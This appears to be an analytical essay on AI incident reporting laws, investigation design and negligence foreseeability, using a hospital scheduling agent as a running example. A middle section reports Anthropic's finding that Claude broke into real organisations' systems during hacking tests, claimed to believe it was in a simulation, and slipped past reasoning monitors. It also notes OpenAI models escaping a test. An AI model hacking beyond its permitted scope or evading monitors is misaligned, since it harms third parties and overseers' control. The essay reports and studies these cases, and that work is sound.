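Abraham and colleagues were able to check the archive against better data in one field, self-driving cars. California requires companies testing these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, with penalties for failing to do so. From January 2019 to February 2025, the archive recorded at most four self-driving incidents in any month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12 (1 is perfect correlation and 0 is none), and allowing for late reporting raised it only to 0.20. When the researchers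 used each series to sort months into phases such as "rare" or "rapidly expanding", the results agreed 15% of the time, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the archive, whose 75 incidents include some outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. It also measures the archive against minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. Even so, a regulator relying on the press would have missed several shifts that are clear in the mandatory reports. Monthly counts in the archive stayed flat while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, which would mean that cars were getting safer as their numbers grew. But the fall was not statistically significant, so it may be noise.

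Where no such records exist, analysts have to estimate the denominator themselves. For the chatbot question, Mengesha and colleagues started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share, and OpenAI's figures on how often its models responded badly, to estimates of American users across all chatbots. They estimated that these conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Bad responses rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but fell from 60% to about 33% of the conversations.

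These estimates depend heavily on one company's data. OpenAI measured bad responses in conversations chosen to be challenging, so applying the percentages to all such conversations probably overstates the failures. When the researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of two, their model gave a 59% probability that harm per use was falling while use was growing, and a 32% probability that the data were inconclusive. Meanwhile, the archive's matching entries had risen from two to twelve, so anyone relying on them alone would have concluded that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous.

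### One case with a known denominator

A developer can sometimes count both how often a failure happened and how often it could have happened. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. In these tests, its model, Claude, receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs where Claude could have obtained internet access and reports three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

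Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about 2.1 per 100,000, but with so few incidents the true rate could be quite different. If incidents occur independently, the 95% confidence interval is 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000. A true rate at the bottom of that range would produce three or more incidents only 2.5% of the time, and a rate at the top would produce three or fewer equally rarely.

The three incidents were not independent, because they all happened in test environments supplied by one outside firm, Irregular, where a misunderstanding between the firm and Anthropic had left internet access open. One shared mistake can produce several incidents or none, so the real uncertainty is wider than the interval. The rate also depends on whether incidents or runs are counted. The three incidents involved six runs, four of which attacked the same organisation, and counting runs gives a rate of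 4.3 per 100,000.

Anthropic later reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts (logs of what the model wrote and did) in which the model also turned out to have internet access. It noticed them in August, while preparing material for an outside investigator, and found a fourth incident among them, from January 2026. Correcting the earlier fraction means adding the missed transcripts to the denominator as well as changing the numerator from three to four.

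Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Four in 481 million is roughly 2,500 times lower than the first rate. Both rates are correct, but the first covers hacking tests in which the internet was accessible, while the second covers nearly everything the company could search.

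Neither figure measures the risk to a customer using Claude. Anthropic ran the tests without the safeguards it puts on released models and had told Claude to attack something, so ordinary use might well be safer. But the search counted only serious break-ins, covered one company, and could find only what its software recognised. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, they missed one of the incidents because they too accepted the model's repeated claim that it was in a simulation.

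The episode also shows how much can go unreported. The earliest of the three incidents reported in July dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing before it contacted them. If Anthropic had not looked, no newspaper or archive would have recorded the incidents.

### What developers must report

Several legislatures have begun to require disclosure, but only from part of the industry. The European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which are those used in sensitive areas listed in the Act, and general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The American state laws cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

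| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (Article 73) | A death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | National authority | No duty to publish; officials must protect trade secrets |
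| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models (Article 55) | The same kinds of serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; injury or death from stolen model weights or loss of control; certain dangerous deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | Reports exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
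| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches, loss of control | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No public disclosure requirement |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same events as in California | 72 hours; 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Aggregated data in an agency report, without trade secrets or security details |

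The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Member states set most penalties for high-risk systems. In the United States, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The rules on which incidents must be reported matter more than the size of the fines. California defines catastrophic risk by events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the Illinois categories include a loss of control that causes death or injury and deception that materially raises catastrophic risk. Anthropic chose to publish its three incidents, most of which would probably have fallen outside these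 laws because they involved no injuries or stolen model weights.

The state laws would hardly affect the hospital whose scheduling agent postponed a cardiac patient. They apply to whoever trained the underlying model, and only if the death counted as a loss of control or part of a catastrophe. The European rules could apply, since the Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that most AI systems worldwide operate outside any incident-reporting scheme. They add that European reports go to different bodies, and that no one has a duty to combine or publish them.

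Each law sets a reporting deadline that runs from when the company learns of the event. This gives developers a reason not to examine their transcripts, since a developer that doesn't know of an event has no deadline to meet. Illinois partly addresses this with outside audits, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes its law as the first in the United States to require them. Each year, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor to check whether it has complied with the Act. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Every three months, the developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risks from using its models internally,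 according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the main duties take effect in January 2028.

Lawyers already disagree about what the audit provisions of Illinois's AI safety law require. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), developers must publish a redacted copy of the audit report with a summary and send it to the state, all within 30 days. According to Crowell & Moring, they must publish only the summary and give officials the report on request. The report must explain each deviation from the Act, and the developer must keep it for the life of the model plus five years. The difference matters to an injured person because a redacted copy could show their lawyer what to demand from the company in a lawsuit, while a summary might show very little.

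According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the agency's own report will contain aggregated incident data, but nothing that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. The report will therefore be more useful for counting incidents than for bringing a lawsuit over a particular one.

Notifications also include little about the cause of an incident unless the law requires an explanation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that public databases hold mostly high-level facts, while developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems. It cites the third draft of the European code of practice for general-purpose models, which would have required signatories to give the authorities a root-cause analysis, including the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that produced them. Engineers could learn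 from such an analysis if the authorities were allowed to share it.

### Investigation without blame

Aviation has the most developed system for learning from failures. Under Annex 13 of the international convention on civil aviation, investigators aim only to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The National Transportation Safety Board does this work in the United States, and it also investigated the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg.

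A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. § 1154, bars litigants from using any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report in a civil suit for damages over a matter in the report. The Board's regulations define that report as the one containing its determinations, including the probable cause. Litigants can use the factual reports written by the Board's investigators. Board staff can testify to facts they gathered, but the Board does not let them serve as expert witnesses on who was at fault.

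If Herzberg's family had taken Uber to trial for damages, their lawyers could have shown the jury that the car detected her in time and that engineers had turned off its emergency brake. They could not have used the Board's conclusion about Uber's safety processes, so they would have needed their own expert to reach it. The statute mentions only civil suits for damages, so it would not have stopped prosecutors from using the Board's report against the backup driver.

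Near misses go to a separate system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can confidentially report mistakes and close calls. NASA runs it, so the reports don't go straight to the regulator, and staff remove names before anyone else reads them. If a pilot inadvertently broke a rule and reports it within ten days, the regulator generally waives the penalty. The waiver excludes accidents and crimes, so it covers cases where there is much to learn and usually nobody to compensate.

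*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) finds that healthcare AI and content moderation have only less standardised equivalents. This makes measurement harder, as well as learning. To work out how often an AI error leads to harm, an analyst also needs to know about the errors that someone caught in time. If the hospital's coordinator corrects the agent's list every Tuesday and tells nobody, the agent's mistakes will go unrecorded until she is away and nobody corrects them.

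Software companies have borrowed part of this approach in the "blameless postmortem", an internal review that looks for faults in the process without blaming individuals. Anthropic cited this practice in July, saying it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It listed precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet before the tests began and monitoring the logs as the tests ran.

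A safety engineer would consider this a good review, but a plaintiff's lawyer would read it as a list of precautions the company did not take. No statute like the Board's shields it. American evidence rules stop a plaintiff from proving negligence by showing that the defendant made repairs after an accident, but many courts don't extend that protection to the investigation that led to the repairs. A company that asks its lawyers to run the review may be able to keep it confidential, but other developers then learn nothing from it.

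### Candour and proof

Confidentiality makes people more willing to admit mistakes. An engineer who expects a jury to read her emails will write them more carefully, or call instead. Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits discourage developers from studying risks applies equally to studying accidents. If every candid report leads to a lawsuit against its author, the companies that report least will seem the safest.

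The patient's family, on the other hand, must prove what the developer did wrong, and the developer holds almost all the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* warns that outsiders cannot hold developers accountable when incident reports stay internal. A privilege broad enough to make every engineer comfortable could keep that evidence from the family, leaving them only the developer's assurance that it has learned from the death.

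The American aviation rule seems to offer a compromise that makes facts available to everyone but keeps official conclusions out of court. A 2005 federal law does something similar in medicine. It lets hospitals send safety analyses to special organisations in confidence, while the patient's original records remain available for a lawsuit. If the hospital used that system, its committee's opinion of the scheduling agent might be privileged, but the schedule that put the patient last would not be.

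The compromise might not work for AI. After a plane crash, the victims' expert can study the wreckage and recorder data and form her own view of the cause. An expert studying an AI incident may need access to the model itself. In its later assessment, Anthropic restarted Claude from points in the incident transcripts, changed the evidence it saw, and checked whether it still attacked. It also examined activity inside the model. Nobody can repeat those experiments with only a log. A rule that released the log but protected the experiments would match the aviation compromise and still leave the plaintiff unable to test the company's explanation.

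Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, largely because Claude had written that it believed everything it encountered was simulated. After the experiments, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude claimed to believe. If the transcripts had been the only evidence, a court would have had little reason to doubt the first account.

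A confidentiality rule for AI would need to come with duties that aviation already has, above all a duty to record. In 2017, the roboticists Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", a counterpart to the flight recorder. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a complete log, a preserved copy of the exact model version and settings, and some way for an independent expert to run them. Keeping a board's opinion from the jury would harm victims fairly little if these were in place, but could make them lose the case otherwise.

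### Who should investigate

For now, developers mostly investigate themselves. They have the best access and can move fast. Anthropic began its review on a Thursday, had found all three incidents by Friday and told the affected organisations on Monday. But it also chose the search method, which missed a set of transcripts, and wrote the first explanation, which it later withdrew.

Hiring an outside investigator gives some independence. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR can read transcripts from well beyond the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. Preparing for the review has already helped, since Anthropic found the missed transcripts while assembling material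 for METR. The terms are generous, but they depended on Anthropic's agreement, and a less willing company could offer narrower terms or refuse an outside investigation.

A government review board has more standing but may not have more power. The United States set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to study major hacks, with members from government and industry, but the board could not compel anyone to give evidence. In January 2025, the government dismissed its members while they were examining a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. An AI board built the same way would have to rely on companies to volunteer information, and the administration could end its work by dismissing its members.

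In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, which would be closer to the transport model. Such a board could demand records and would outlast any single contract, but its scope would be a problem. The transport board deals with a few kinds of vehicle, and its investigators know what a crash looks like. AI failures occur in hospitals, benefits offices and software companies, and a single board would need some expertise in all of them. The expert panels for each field that Abraham and colleagues suggest would be a lighter alternative. They would judge whether a type of harm is growing or under control and leave individual accidents to others. In the self-driving case, though, the researchers themselves acted as the panel, so the idea still needs to be tested with people who don't already know the answer.

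A workable division might leave existing investigators in charge of their own fields and give an AI board the technical work they cannot do, such as rerunning the model. The transport board would still investigate a bus crash, and a health authority a hospital death. The design also has to settle who can take part in an investigation. The transport board invites manufacturers and airlines because it needs their engineers, and excludes lawyers and anyone representing claimants. It makes up for this by publishing the factual record in a public docket. An AI board that invited developers into its investigations would have to publish the record too, or the developer would learn far more about the accident than the people injured in it.

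## Foreseeability: what a developer must have been able to predict

Even if an investigation gives the dead patient's family the logs, a copy of the model and an expert who can explain why the agent ranked her so low, they still have to show that a reasonable developer could have anticipated the harm. The outcome may depend on whether the court asks if the developer could have predicted a general mistake, such as ranking an urgent patient too low, or the exact chain of events inside the model.

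### The flaming rat and the poisoned household

The best-known illustration is *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels*, a 1949 Mississippi case. A young man was cleaning a company's coin-operated machines with gasoline, in a room with a lit gas heater. A rat with gasoline in its fur ran out of one machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. The company argued that nobody could have foreseen a burning rat. The court held it liable anyway, because an explosion is the kind of accident to expect when someone uses gasoline near a flame.

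Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, applies the case to machine learning. She argues that if developers know a certain type of model behaves unexpectedly, then erratic behaviour is itself a foreseeable risk, whatever form it takes. This describes the risk much more broadly than the court did. A company that knows gasoline is dangerous near a flame can turn off the heater or use a different cleaning fluid. But the risk of erratic behaviour covers every harm an AI system could do, so a developer who foresees it knows only to be careful in general.

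The legal scholar Ryan Calo has imagined a harder case, in which a hybrid car's learning software experiments with ways to save fuel. The software finds that the car runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs the engine overnight in a closed garage, and the carbon monoxide kills everyone in the house. The designers would have expected a self-driving car to hit things, but they may never have considered carbon monoxide poisoning.

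If the foreseeable kind of accident is a road collision, the poisoning falls outside it and the relatives may recover nothing. Yet people have long known that an engine running in a closed garage can kill. A designer who asked what might happen if the software started the engine with nobody present might well have thought of exhaust fumes. If the accident is described as poisoning from an engine left running in a closed garage, the designers are in much the same position as the company with the gasoline.

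| Case | Exact path | Kind of accident | Broadest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaming rat | A rat carries fire from a heater into a machine | Gasoline explodes near an open flame | A worker gets hurt |
| Calo's car | Software learns to charge the battery by running the engine at night in a garage | Exhaust builds up when the engine starts in an enclosed space | A car hurts somebody |
| Hospital agent | A rare referral format lowers one patient's rank | The agent ranks an urgent patient too low and her surgery comes too late | An AI system malfunctions |

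Almost any accident looks unforeseeable when described in enough detail and foreseeable when described generally enough. A practical way to choose a description is to ask whether a careful person could have used it to decide which precaution to take. For example, "The agent ranks an urgent patient too low" is specific enough to suggest testing urgent cases and having a surgeon check the list, while "An AI system malfunctions" is too general to suggest any particular precaution.

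### Foreseeability at each stage of a lawsuit

Early English law made wrongdoers pay for the direct consequences of their acts, foreseeable or not. As Abungu recounts, courts began to rely on foreseeability in the nineteenth century, when industry created new risks and judges needed a limit on liability. Foreseeability can also extend liability. In 1916, New York's highest court held that Buick could owe a duty of care to people who had not bought a car from it directly, because a badly made car would foreseeably injure them.

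In 1928 the same court decided *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*. A railway guard had accidentally dislodged a package of fireworks, which fell and exploded, injuring Helen Palsgraf some distance away. Judge Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen danger to a person in her position. Judge Andrews dissented, arguing that people owe a duty of care to everyone and that a jury should consider foreseeability later, when it decides on proximate cause.

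American states still disagree about whether courts should consider foreseeability when deciding if a defendant owed a duty. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have removed it from that decision, reasoning that judges misuse it and that it depends on facts a jury should weigh. Most states have kept it. Cardi reviewed the case law of every American jurisdiction in 2011 and found courts about evenly divided over what has to be foreseeable: the harm, harm to the particular plaintiff, the risk, or foreseeability in general. Most looked closely at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. Only a handful consistently asked whether the defendant's conduct had created some general type of danger.

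The choice matters most at the duty stage because a judge decides duty, often before trial. If the judge adopts the developer's detailed description of the hospital death, the family's case never reaches a jury.

Juries take a broader view of foreseeability when they decide whether a defendant breached its duty, since most states don't require the exact injury to have been foreseeable. A defendant must take more care when the danger is greater, so a company whose agent assigns operating rooms has to test it more thoroughly than one whose agent assigns meeting rooms.

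When deciding proximate cause, the jury looks again at the individual plaintiff. Abungu lists three reasons a claim can fail at this stage: the injury was of an unforeseeable type, it came about through an unexpected chain of events, or the victim was outside the foreseeable zone of danger. But the flaming-rat decision and two older cases that Abungu cites suggest that a strange chain of events does not always defeat a claim. In one of the older cases, a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track until it struck a passenger in a second crash. In the other, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which later fell and killed a bystander. Both courts found the injuries foreseeable.

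These precedents help the family, but they don't bind a jury to a particular level of description. Sympathy may also influence the choice of level. *The Foreseeability Paradox*, a 2026 conference paper by Rane, reviews psychological research in which people rated a harm as more foreseeable when the victim was vulnerable, such as a child or a disabled person. This fits the legal realist view that judges often reach a moral conclusion first and find the doctrine afterwards.

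### Unpredictability as a design decision

Many scholars think AI strains this system. Yavar Bathaee, for instance, asks how a reasonable person could be expected to foresee what a model will do when its developers cannot. Abungu answers that the developers chose to build a model they couldn't predict.

He borrows the idea of "abstraction choices" from the scholars Andrew Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Elizabeth Kumar. In formal abstraction, an engineer describes a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. A coffee machine, for example, takes in water and beans and produces coffee. An engineer who defines the problem this way leaves out where the beans come from, and so implicitly decides that the beans are somebody else's responsibility.

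Abungu argues that AI developers do the same with interpretability. They set out to find whatever function gives the most accurate output, whether or not a person can follow it. They could use simpler systems, such as decision trees or explicit rules, but usually don't because these are less accurate or harder to scale. Developers also choose to make AI agents autonomous. In reinforcement learning, a developer specifies a reward and lets the model search for strategies that earn it, and so gives up the ability to say how the model will handle every situation. Abungu concludes that a developer who gave up control for performance shouldn't escape liability by pointing to the lack of control. He compares this to cases where American courts shifted the burden of proof to a defendant whose own conduct had left the plaintiff without evidence. California has already barred the related defence that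 an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

Abungu considers three replies. The first is that unpredictability may be inherent in complex systems, whatever their designers choose. He finds this persuasive but incomplete, because developers could still reduce unpredictability considerably by taking more into account when defining the problem. The second is that developers spend heavily on interpretability research. He regards this as an attempt to repair opacity after the fact, and as secondary to performance. The third is that the whole industry uses these methods, which might suggest that they are reasonable. He answers that courts have often found industry custom to fall short of reasonable care.

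The argument is stronger for some products than for others. A hospital could schedule operations with explicit rules, so a company that sold it a neural network for the job chose an unpredictable system when it had a real alternative. Nobody knows how to build a general-purpose assistant out of decision trees, so its developer could only build an opaque one or none. Abungu partly concedes this when he writes that abstraction choices are "the reason the technology functions as it does". For systems without a transparent alternative, it may be more useful to examine the decision to let them act in a dangerous setting, and the checks that accompanied that decision.

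### Abungu's proposal

Abungu limits his reform to lawsuits against developers for personal injuries caused by highly autonomous agents. He means agents that plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal set by a person, or that write and run their own code without prompting. Under his proposal, courts would leave the law alone where foreseeability already favours plaintiffs. They would replace detailed inquiries into duty with broad categories of foreseeable harm, but keep detailed inquiries for breach and proximate cause.

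The effect depends on the state. Oregon's courts effectively presume foreseeability at the duty stage, so nothing would change there. Iowa and Nebraska also presume a duty but let strong policy reasons defeat it. The hospital agent's developer might argue, for example, that the benefits of AI in healthcare outweigh the danger of open-ended liability. Abungu would reject that argument and accept only extraordinary reasons, such as national security or a serious risk to other people's physical safety.

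The biggest change would be in states like New York, where judges examine the facts of each case before recognising a duty. There the family would have to show from the start that this scheduling error was a foreseeable result of the developer's conduct. The developer would reply that the error arose from an interaction between its planning algorithms and the hospital's data, and a judge who agreed could dismiss the case. Kentucky moved away from this approach because its judges were too often ending cases in defendants' favour before trial. Under Abungu's rule, the judge would ask only whether the patient suffered a personal injury through the misuse, misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) or malfunction of the developer's agent. The case would go to a jury because she did suffer such an injury.

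The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from the test for duty. They think it is unreasonable to hold people responsible for injuries whether or not they were foreseeable, and pointless because nobody takes precautions against something they cannot foresee. Abungu replies that courts that have done this still consider foreseeability at later stages. He finds the point about precautions more persuasive, but notes that compensation is also a goal and that easier lawsuits may encourage developers to use more transparent models. He could have added that developers who cannot foresee a particular failure may still know that their model will produce some failures, and can limit what the agent is allowed to do.

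Abungu tells critics who worry about upsetting settled doctrine that his reform covers a narrow class of cases, and that judges also had to revise the law during the industrial revolution. He replies similarly to the concern that liability would discourage innovation, adding that careful developers could still win on breach or proximate cause. The class of cases may not stay narrow, since Abungu expects agents to take on increasingly consequential work. He considers requiring plaintiffs to trace their injury to a specific abstraction choice, but decides against it because the risks of such choices are inseparable from the benefits.

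The phrase "misuse, misalignment or malfunction" covers almost every way an agent could injure someone, so foreseeability would hardly limit duty in the cases Abungu's proposal applies to. Abungu accepts this because the restriction to personal injury and the later stages would still limit liability. But his proposal moves the argument about descriptions from the judge to the jury without settling it. He would still let developers argue at proximate cause that the specific harm was not foreseeable, so the family would hear the story of the rare referral format again in front of a jury.

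### Whether some AI failures are beyond anyone's foresight

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) argues that some AI systems fail in ways too complex for anyone to anticipate, which could leave victims with no claim. They think this affects strict liability as well as negligence, because the law imposes strict liability on people who create a danger they can control, and nobody can control a danger they cannot recognise.

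Three examples involve neural networks. In one experiment, researchers trained a system to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it, and the system learned to look for the snow. In another, patterned spectacle frames fooled a facial recognition system. In the third, changes invisible to the human eye made a network label a school bus an ostrich.

These examples don't quite support the conclusion. The researchers in the wolf experiment chose the snowy photographs on purpose, so they at least expected the system to rely on the snow. The other two examples were deliberate attacks. All three have been public for years, and a developer who reads the technical literature should know that image classifiers can rely on irrelevant backgrounds and that small changes can fool them. Erdélyi and Erdélyi say that strict liability requires a defendant to foresee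 at least the type of harm. Their examples show that people can't predict a particular error, but don't show whether they can predict the type of harm.

Their argument would be stronger for an AI system that caused a kind of injury nobody had thought of. Calo's car comes close, but only if the court ignores what people know about engines in garages. For unforeseeable failures, Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose a compensation fund paid for at least partly by the AI industry. For foreseeable ones, they want courts to count AI's social benefits in the developer's favour, so that a precaution is required only if the expected harm is greater than the precaution's cost and the social benefit combined. For the hospital, that could mean excusing a missing test because scheduling agents are useful overall, even if the test would have cost very little and left the agent just as useful. It would be fairer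 to count only the benefits that would be lost by taking the precaution.

### A foreseeable category of harm

Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch, whose work Abungu summarises, think a defendant need only have been able to foresee the general category of risk. Weil acknowledges that complex alignment failures and malicious misuse create uncertainty about foreseeability, but he asks judges deciding on proximate cause to hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if it couldn't have anticipated the specific harm. Herbosch applies a similar standard to both users and developers, and concludes that negligence law needs adjustments rather than an overhaul. Lior finds that AI has not displaced traditional doctrines such as foreseeability and proximate cause.

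In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief that cited six court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawyers in the early cases often said they hadn't known the software could make things up. That excuse has become much weaker since 2024, because the American Bar Association and several state bars have told lawyers to learn the limits of these tools before using them. Although nobody can predict which case a chatbot will invent, a lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases also knows to look up every citation.

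Restrepo and colleagues also argue mathematically that such fabrications are foreseeable. They reduce a language model to a single attention head, the component that determines how much weight each earlier word gets in choosing the next. They represent four kinds of content (facts, sound law, an unusual question and fabrication) as vectors, and the model always produces the kind that best matches the context so far. Given a prompt that mixes facts with an unsettled legal question, it repeats two facts, produces six units of sound law and then switches to fabrication. They attribute the switch to the unsettled question, but with the numbers they chose, removing the question makes the fabrication start sooner. The model shows that output could switch abruptly from good to bad, but the record of real incidents and warnings is much better evidence that fabrication is foreseeable.

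The main objection to relying on categories is that they can be too broad to exclude any accident. If a developer only has to foresee that AI may malfunction, foreseeability will never protect any developer, and only the other elements, chiefly breach and cause in fact, will limit liability. It helps to ask which precaution a category suggests. Suppose the hospital's agent had tried to shorten the waiting list by writing to patients that their operations were unnecessary, and one of them stayed at home and died. If the developer had given the agent the ability to message patients, it should have foreseen that some messages might be dangerously wrong, and it could have required a person to approve them. If the agent had gained access to the messaging system through a flaw that nobody knew about, the developer would have a much better defence, even though both deaths resulted from a malfunction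 in the broad sense.

Defining the harm by category can also make it foreseeable to too many people. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that Lior's argument that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class helps to establish a duty of care, but points out that it doesn't divide the fault among several parties. If the developer could have foreseen that its agent would misrank urgent patients, so could the hospital, and perhaps the coordinator who used the list every morning. Weil's and Herbosch's approach can keep all of them in the lawsuit, but a court needs other rules to decide how much each should pay.

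### The reason for the failure, and who used the system

*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, a position paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, suggests a different basis for liability, the reason the system failed. It agrees that AI makes errors nobody could foresee, and argues that this "foreseeability gap" causes many of the difficulties in applying tort law to AI. Under its proposal, developers would have to prioritise provenance, roughly a record of where each part of a system came from and what has happened to it since.

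This approach would suit the hospital case if records showed that the developer had removed unusual referrals from the training data to save time. The family could then point to that decision rather than argue about the level of description. The approach helps less when nobody can find the reason, which happens often with neural networks, and it relies on records that the developer creates and keeps. Finding the reason afterwards also doesn't show that anyone could have known it beforehand. The family would still have to show that the decision was careless when the developer made it, unless the law dropped the fault requirement, which would bring the approach closer to strict liability.

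Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, argues that describing AI as autonomous, unexplainable and unpredictable misleads people who are assessing whether existing liability rules still work. In her view, AI causes harm only through particular applications, and the main challenge for tort law is that many people's conduct contributes to that harm.

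The hospital death supports Kim's account. The agent produced a list, and the patient died because the hospital had arranged for staff to follow it. A court can examine that arrangement without understanding neural networks. Kim's account works less well the less time there is between output and harm. When an agent can cancel an operation by itself, people still chose to give it that power, but whether the choice was reasonable depends partly on how predictable the agent was. Unpredictability is then one of the facts a reasonable hospital should have considered, a smaller role than Erdélyi and Erdélyi give it.

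### The foreseeability paradox

All these approaches ask what a reasonable developer could have known, which depends on how hard developers look. Rane describes a paradox in which ordinary people cannot predict harmful AI behaviour, while the developers who could, given time and resources, currently have the least incentive to try.

Rane explains the first half with research on how people understand one another. We predict other people's behaviour by imagining what they think and want, and we do the same with software that talks like a person. In the 1960s, users confided in ELIZA, a simple chatbot whose creator had meant to show how limited such programs were. Modern language models are much more persuasive, because developers train them to give answers that people rate highly. Fluent speech is usually a sign of good sense in a person, but not in a model. Rane's example is an experiment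 in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office shop. Claude stocked up on cubes of the metal tungsten, which customers would not have expected from their experience of human shopkeepers. She concludes that consumers should not be responsible for foreseeing how AI will behave.

Developers can predict a model's failures better than outsiders can, because they can run it many times, vary its settings, and measure how often it does something dangerous. If its code is secret, outsiders can only study its behaviour and guess at the rest. But each test also creates a document that could be used against the developer in court, and Ramakrishnan warns that lawsuits may discourage developers from studying their own systems. If the hospital agent's developer had found that the agent ranked some cardiac patients too low, the company would have had to fix it, warn the hospital or delay the sale,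 and the family's lawyer could later have shown the results to a jury. A developer that never ran the test could say that nobody had any reason to expect the problem.

Knowledge of a danger can create a duty that would not otherwise exist. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a psychiatric patient had threatened to kill a particular person and later did so. The court held that the danger was foreseeable enough to help create a duty to protect the victim. A company that concludes from this that knowing about risks increases its liability may choose to learn less about them.

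Negligence law has a partial answer, because it also covers what a defendant should have known. In the classic case, *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack next to his neighbour's property, ignored repeated warnings that it might catch fire, and argued after it burned that he hadn't been clever enough to understand the danger. The court judged him by what a reasonable person would have known. A developer that skips tests its competitors run can expect to be judged the same way. This standard is harder to apply to an untested model, because nobody may know what the model does, whereas the fire risk of hay was common knowledge. The family would have to show which test a reasonable developer would have run, and experiments suggest that hindsight would distort the jury's answer.

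The paradox is only a tendency. Developers test their models for commercial and regulatory reasons, and in 2026 Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for break-ins and published what it found. But Anthropic did this voluntarily, and Rane wants the incentives to work for companies that wouldn't.

### Rane's presumptions

Rane proposes presumptions, which are assumptions that hold unless someone disproves them. Regulators would assume that people will mistakenly attribute human qualities to AI, and that developers need incentives to test for safety and share the results. Courts would assume that AI behaviour is fundamentally different from human behaviour and harder to predict. They would also assume that nobody should use AI for decisions that carry a significant risk of harming people.

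She lists four things that could help rebut the presumptions:

- public analyses that describe the full range of the model's behaviour
- tests by independent third parties on a representative sample of its actual uses
- data and code that outsiders can use to check those evaluations
- a review process for any new use of a model that has already passed assessment.

A court deciding whether the behaviour was reasonably foreseeable would also ask whether unpredictable behaviour could cause serious harm in that setting and whether a person could override the system.

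In the hospital case, the developer would start in a weak position because mistakes in scheduling urgent surgery can obviously harm people. It could strengthen its position by publishing tests that an independent body had run on referrals from several hospitals. Its position would be weaker if it had designed the agent for outpatient appointments and then sold it for surgery without another review. A developer that had tested nothing would have no evidence to rebut the presumption, and the family would no longer have to guess what tests might have shown.

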